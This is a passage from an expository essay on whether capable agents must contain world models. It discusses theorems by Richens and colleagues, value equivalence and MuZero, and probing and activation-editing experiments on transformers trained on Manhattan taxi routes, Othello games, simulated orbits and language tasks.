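Richens and colleagues study agents whose actions change the environment. They contrast their result with Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations. Their environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching a state eventually or in the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The number $n$ is the *depth*. The agent reaches each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability.

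Let $p$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that for $n>1$ the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the agent must try the action ten times, and its first move commits it to betting either that at most $r$ of the tries will lead to the chosen state or that more than $r$ will. An optimal agent takes whichever bet is more likely to succeed. If it bets on "more than $r$" for $r=2$ and on "at most $r$" for $r=3$, then $p$, the probability that a try leads to the chosen state, must lie between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred tries, the interval is about a tenth as wide. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, not access to its internals.

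For $p=0.5$ and $n=101$, the bound is 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.10 for an agent that succeeds half as often as it could. Even a mediocre agent must therefore have fairly accurate probabilities built into its policy, provided that it performs this well on long sequences of sub-goals and does not fail completely at any of them. For $p=0.01$, the bound is 0.014 even for an optimal agent. This is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem allows an agent to be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also simulated agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

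If a short-sighted agent is optimal for every goal that it must reach in the next step, its policy still gives no informative bound on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to rank its actions, so it makes the same choice whether two actions lead to the goal with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

A regulator does not meet the theorem's conditions either. Depth is the number of sub-goals, not the time spent pursuing them, and a regulator that has held its error at zero for a year has pursued only one goal.

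*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the original theorem's assumptions that the agent acts deterministically and observes the whole state. If the agent's choices can be random, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that settles every either-or goal by tossing a coin still achieves at least half the best possible probability of success, yet its choices give no information about the environment.

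Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose the agent can bet either that the next try will succeed or that the next $k$ tries will all fail. If each try succeeds with probability $p=0.2$, an optimal agent prefers to bet on seven failures over one success, since $0.8^7\approx0.21$, but on one success over eight failures, since $0.8^8\approx0.17$. This switch alone places $p$ between about 0.19 and 0.20. The number of goals the proof needs for each transition grows only linearly in $n$, and the error shrinks like $\log n/n$.

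In the extension to partial observation, the goals still refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can reach a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals refer to observations instead, Cifuentes notes, an optimal agent need not have the true probabilities. In the extreme case, where all states look alike, its best policy does not depend on those probabilities. A regulator's goal also refers to observations, because it concerns only the measured error.

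The theorems establish that the information is present in the policy, meaning everything the agent would do for every goal in the set. Richens and colleagues say this does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. They also find that reaching many goals in one environment requires less knowledge than coping with many environments. If one variable affects another within the same time step, the transition probabilities generally do not reveal which is the cause. An agent can reach every goal without knowing this, but it needs that knowledge when someone intervenes on one of the two variables.

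### A model that is correct for its task

Perhaps premise 3 asks for too much. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one should distinguish between models only by the calculations for which the agent will use them. A planning agent typically evaluates a policy $\pi$ by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state:

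$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy chooses, $S'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $v$ is a function that assigns a value to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and every function in those sets.

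The wrong plant model with coefficients 4 and 2 fits this definition. Under the policy $u=-2x$, it predicts the same distribution of next states as the true model, so with the same rewards the two models are value equivalent for that policy and every function $v$. They are no longer value equivalent if the set of policies also includes $u=-1.5x$.

Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast the set of equivalent models shrinks. Take an environment with $|\mathcal S|$ states, $|\mathcal A|$ actions and known rewards. For $m$ policies and $k$ functions that are suitably independent of one another, the dimension of the set is at most

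$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big).$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, a single policy cannot bring this bound below 300, no matter how many functions are added. Four policies and ten functions bring it to zero, leaving only the true model.

There are good reasons to stop short of that point. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model's capacity is limited, training it to predict transitions as well as possible can miss another model of the same capacity that gives exactly the right values. They argue that value equivalence underlies the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) similarly says that effort in classical model learning may go to irrelevant aspects of the environment. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, defines the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible.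 The post *some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* goes further, suggesting that an agent mainly needs a good value function and that the model of the environment matters less.

If "accurate" means correct for the task, premise 3 becomes almost true by definition, and the conclusion gives no reason to expect success at a different task. By that definition of "accurate", the controller with estimates 4 and 2 had an accurate model until its target changed.

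### Excitation and breadth of testing

The informative theorems follow the same pattern as the results on persistent excitation. Each condition under which the system must succeed rules out some models, and if the conditions are varied enough, only the true model remains.

| Setting | What has to vary | Conclusion if it varies enough | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control | Frequencies in the signal | Correct parameters | Any of a set of parameters may remain |
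| Regulator with a stored summary | Games it may have to play | Summary equivalent to the full distribution | Summary may keep only what the games require |
| Decisions under interventions | Changes to the environment | Causal graph and probabilities | Some causal links may stay undetermined |
| Goal-directed agents | Multi-step goals | Transition probabilities within a bound | No informative bound for one-step goals |
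| Planning with a learned model | Policies and value functions | The exact model | Any of a set of equivalent models may remain |

The parallel between persistent excitation and breadth of success is an analogy. None of these theorems about agents follows from the theory of persistent excitation, and no source here proves a more general result that covers both. Persistent excitation is a property of the data during learning, and it leads to correct estimates only if the learning rule uses the data properly. The theorems of Richens and colleagues instead depend on how broadly the agent can succeed after learning, and they apply however it acquired its abilities. The closest connection is Richens and Everitt's remark that an agent cannot succeed broadly if its training data leave open a question on which broad success depends.

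In both cases, when conditions are narrow, the model may or may not be accurate. For example, the estimates for the two steady forces could still end at the true values by chance.

A trained network sees far richer data than one sinusoid, which is one objection to comparing AI systems with regulators. The training text of a large language model is more like noise with a continuous spectrum than like $\sin 2t$, and such noise can excite any number of parameters. This is a strong reason to expect more accurate models from networks than from a regulator in steady state. But data that are rich overall can still be poor in a particular direction, as they are for a regulator when one oscillator is weak or silent. Data can rule out a wrong model only if they include cases where it disagrees with the right one, and a large dataset may still lack those cases.

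Training may also favour simple models, and the simplest model that fits may be the correct one. The regulator's adaptation rule does not favour simplicity, and when only the frequency 2 was active, it left the internal model with an idle second oscillator at a false frequency. A bias towards simplicity would have removed that oscillator but would not have supplied the missing frequency 3. Simplicity helps more when different conditions obey a common law. In the example of the plant with the cubic term, all four weights of the internal model depend on the single number $\sigma$, so a learner that found this law could infer the component at $3\sigma$ from a signal that contained only $\sigma$. Wentworth's theorem assumes that the regulator stores no unnecessary information, and whether the training of real networks comes close to this is an empirical question.

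The hardest difference to set aside is that no weight in a network is labelled as an estimate, so it is less clear what a "wrong estimate" would be. In the regulator, an engineer has designated one number as the estimate of a frequency, and anyone can compare it with the true frequency. In a network, different weights can also compute the same function. An error can still be defined by its consequences. For example, the frozen regulator with the frequencies 2 and 1 lets the table shake once the force at frequency 3 starts, whatever its parameters are called. Richens and colleagues likewise infer probabilities from an agent's choices, not its weights.

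Their main theorem, however, recovers the environment's true probabilities from an agent that is already competent, so it cannot reveal a mistaken model. To recover the agent's own model, right or wrong, they assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. They therefore assume from the start that the agent has a model, which is what premise 2 was supposed to establish.

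## Experiments on what successful AI systems have learned about their worlds

Researchers who build an environment can compare a network's model of it with the truth, without assuming beforehand that the network has a model. In most such experiments, they train a small network from scratch on a task involving a street map, a board game or simulated planets. Once the network does the task almost perfectly, they test what it has learned beyond how to do the task well.

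A high score doesn't necessarily show that a system has learned much about its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

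### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues uses the street network of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training example consists of an origin, a destination and the compass directions from one to the other. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next direction without giving them a map. They trained one on 2.9 million shortest paths, another on 31 million paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

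For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move it ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 75% of moves |
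|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest paths in the training data average just under 40 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of the rides contain at least one detour. About a third of the first network's rides failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make the network take a street that does not exist.

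The shortest taxi routes contain no wrong turns, so they contain no information about how to recover from one, whereas random walks include wrong turns of every kind. This difference is similar to that between a regulator exposed to a single sinusoid and one exposed to many. But the random-walk network also had far more training data and more parameters than the first network, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the routes.

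A detour test can reveal a failure that ordinary routes do not show, but it does not identify the cause. The network may have a wrong map, lose track of its position or plan badly. To isolate the map, Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from routes that the random-walk network generated between 6,400 pairs of intersections. They added a false street only when no real one fit the route. The resulting map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, they put random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those was much closer to the real one.

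They also compared different routes to the same intersection. If two rides have reached the same place and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both. On this *compression* test, the random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 and the shortest-path network scored 0.10. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

### An accurate map in the random-walk network

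Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally at each step, over many moments when a taxi was there. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the average closest to the current activations. This method identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

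The activations also contained information about the streets. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, which estimates a quantity from weighted sums of the activations, to predict where each move would lead. The probe predicted the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves at intersections left out of its training.

A network may contain information that it does not use, so Beckmann and colleagues also edited the activations. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the pattern for its true intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move led to the same destination. The network then output the correct move for the substituted intersection in 93% of 200 test cases. A random intersection's pattern had this effect in only 8% of cases.

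If the map is accurate, overlap between the network's patterns for different intersections can explain the illegal moves. The patterns overlap because there are more than 4,500 of them, mostly in a space of 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not at the true position. This happens mainly late in long rides that are still far from their destination. Such rides are rare in training, where taxis start about 9 moves from their destination. The pairs used to reconstruct the map are a median of 32 moves apart.

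This also suggests why the control with random mistakes was misleading. Random mistakes are unrelated to one another, but a network that loses track of its location makes moves that fit some other intersection. The compression test had a similar weakness. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations showed the correct shared intersection for both routes. This included the 94 pairs that failed the test, where the network made its errors later, on the continuations.

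In control theory's terms, the map corresponds to the plant's parameters and the taxi's position to its state. A controller with the right parameters can still fail if its estimate of the state is poor. So failure, like success, is ambiguous evidence about a model. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout a ride, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. But with forced detours, the success rate rose only from 63% to 72%, so either losing track of the position explains only part of the problem or the correction was incomplete.

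The reversal does not extend to the other two networks. By the same method, only 12.7% of intersections reached 90% accuracy in the shortest-path network, and 17.1% in the network trained with altered street lengths. The patterns gave the exact set of legal moves for 18% and 22% of intersections respectively, compared with 99% in the random-walk network. These figures are low for a network that finds the shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues reported that a linear probe found the shortest-path network's current intersection in 91% of cases, but they used a different probe and averaged over positions on ordinary routes.

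Network size does not explain the difference, because a random-walk network with about as many parameters as the shortest-path network had 99.7% of its intersections above the threshold. The remaining explanations are the kind of route and the amount of data, and these experiments do not separate their effects.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making the networks deeper improved them considerably, while making them wider hardly helped. Its evaluation avoids pairs of intersections that require longer planning than the training routes did, so that planning failures do not count against the learned map. It proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this method raised the share of correctly recovered streets from 82% to 95%, but raised success under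 detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

The idea of editing a network's model to test whether the network uses it goes back to experiments with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of all the discs, which change throughout the game.

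Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal in 0.01% of positions. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, its error rate was 0.02%.

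They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with one hidden layer, which can also compute nonlinear functions, was wrong on 1.7%. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%.

A nonlinear probe can mislead, however, because it might itself compute the board from a record of the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The comparison with an untrained network makes this less likely, but editing the network's activations gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, they counted an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The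 edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. The network codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe trained on these labels correctly classified 99.6% of squares, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even in a network with one layer.

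The significance of a probe's accuracy depends on how much of the answer is obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured this for Othello with a classifier that had no access to the network. The classifier was given who had placed each disc but did not work out which discs had flipped, and it got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When discs were instead labelled as the player's own or the opponent's, the classifier reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, a difference that requires information about flips.

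The network has other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. At that stage of the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board changed the predicted moves even late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors. So an edit can show that a representation affects the output, but not that the output always depends on it.

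Expert data produced a worse model here as well. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 140,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal in 5.2% of positions, and the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. In their paper on taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues forced both Othello networks to continue from moves the networks would not have chosen. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the championship network failed immediately. The championship network had also seen less than a hundredth as many games.

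### New tasks in the same world

A network that uses its model for the task it was trained on may not use that model when it learns something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training the network further on small sets of new examples. For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves and recorded its outputs for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

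If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello before learning the labels scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. A transformer that learned the same labels without prior training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello first did not help. All the sequences came from the first ten moves of a game, so the result may not hold for later positions.

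Networks trained on Othello tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to output the whole board, they often produced one that had some squares wrong but the same legal next moves as the real board.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) relates this pattern to training. Some squares do not affect which moves are legal next, so the error on the next move does not directly train the network to represent them. Whether the network represents them depends on indirect effects, such as their usefulness for predicting later moves. These squares are similar to a weakly excited direction in parameter space, about which the data contain only a little information.

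This result is compatible with the editing experiments because the two kinds of test measure different things. Editing shows that the network uses the board when it predicts moves. Further training can change every weight in the network, which may then fit 100 labels in an easier way than through the board. A network can also group states by their legal moves and still distinguish the states within a group. In the random-walk taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns, although the network distinguishes almost all of them. They also found that the grouping helps, because when the network confuses the taxi's position with a similar intersection, it can often still make a legal move.

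### Orbits without gravity

In a physics test from the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It predicted the planets' next positions from their positions so far. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the data.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

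$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points. The resulting forces were poor. A simple method that looked up the most similar known cases did well when given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples were sufficient for a learner with the right variables.

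They also trained the network on force magnitudes from thousands of solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its answers. In one sample of systems the best formula was

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which does not involve distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas. The exact formulas probably mean little, because a search for a formula will return something even if the numbers follow no law. The more informative result is that the true variables led to Newton's law in every sample and the network's answers never did.

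*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on them. The best linear prediction of the coordinates from the network's internal codes for the symbols had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

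Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. The result depended on how many past positions a network could use:

| Past positions available | Reading of the force ($R^2$) | Reading of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network's activations describe the shape of the whole orbit, as Kepler's laws do, when it is given a long history of positions, but they describe the force when it is given only two. The network with the long history made more accurate predictions, so choosing by prediction accuracy would have selected the network that represented the force less accurately.

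A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. For a small time step $\Delta$, a planet with position $\mathbf r$ and acceleration $\mathbf a$ satisfies

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta)\approx2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta)+\Delta^2\,\mathbf a(t).$$

A network that predicts the next position from the last two has to compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. Restricting the network to two positions therefore forces it to calculate a Newtonian quantity, but also makes the high probe score less surprising. The method works here because every simulated sun has the same mass. In the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied, and two positions would not be enough to determine it.

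The evidence for a Newtonian model comes only from linear probes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such probes can find only quantities the researcher already has in mind. They did not test whether the two-position network learns new mechanics tasks more easily, which was the test the original network failed. Their results explain why the original network lacked usable forces and show how to make forces readable, but they do not show that a network has learned mechanics in a form it can apply elsewhere.

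### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, the game-playing program trained for value equivalence, plans by using its learned model to simulate possible continuations and evaluate them. If the model is accurate, the search should be able to evaluate any way of playing, including ones MuZero has not tried.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) reports that MuZero's learned model generalises poorly to unfamiliar policies, which limits how much planning can improve on what MuZero already does. MuZero still succeeds partly because its search starts from a learned guess about which actions are good, which steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

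The controller with the estimates 4 and 2 had a similar advantage, since its model predicted correctly under its own gain and wrongly under others. MuZero's games would not reveal such errors if its search rarely reaches the actions where they matter. Testing the model on policies MuZero would not choose is like forcing a taxi to take detours.

### Language models and video models

Large language models are harder to test because nobody can write down the whole world that their training text describes, but researchers can test a small part of it. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a compression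 score of 0.21. The models tested are long out of date, so their scores don't show how current models would perform. The method would still apply because it needs only a model's answers.

Reading a language model's activations raises the problem of obvious answers again. Garg re-examined several published probes by training simple classifiers on the wording of the input alone:

| What the probe reads | Score from wording alone | Published probe |
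|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Age, gender, education or status of a chatbot's user (accuracy) | 92% to 98% | 94% to 98% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 49% | 97% |

For New York City and the chatbot users, the published scores are no evidence that the probes detected anything beyond the wording. For the users, this is partly because language models playing people with those attributes produced the conversations, and the text gave the attributes away. The third result is much stronger. Wording that distinguishes true from false number comparisons is useless for judging translations, so the probe must have read something more general from the activations. Only an intervention can show whether the language model *uses* that information.

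A probe's score can also fall because the data contain less information about the quantity being probed, even if the network's representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task that requires estimating how much the studies' true effects differ. When the data changed, the probe's $R^2$ for this hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34. But the best score possible from the same data also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probe still reached about 85% of the best possible score.

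Predicting text or video also differs from predicting the effects of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately learning what each action would cause. *RolloutFaith* (2026) lists several tests aimed at this difference in models that generate video, including whether a commanded action has the right result in the predicted scene, whether an object stays consistent after being out of view, and whether a change to the environment has the same effect in the model's simulation as in reality.

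These tests compare outputs or examine the model at a single step. But a video model uses its own predictions as input, so a representation's effect on the next frame may fade or grow in later frames. *RolloutFaith* therefore proposes changing an internal representation once and following the effect through all the frames the model generates afterwards.
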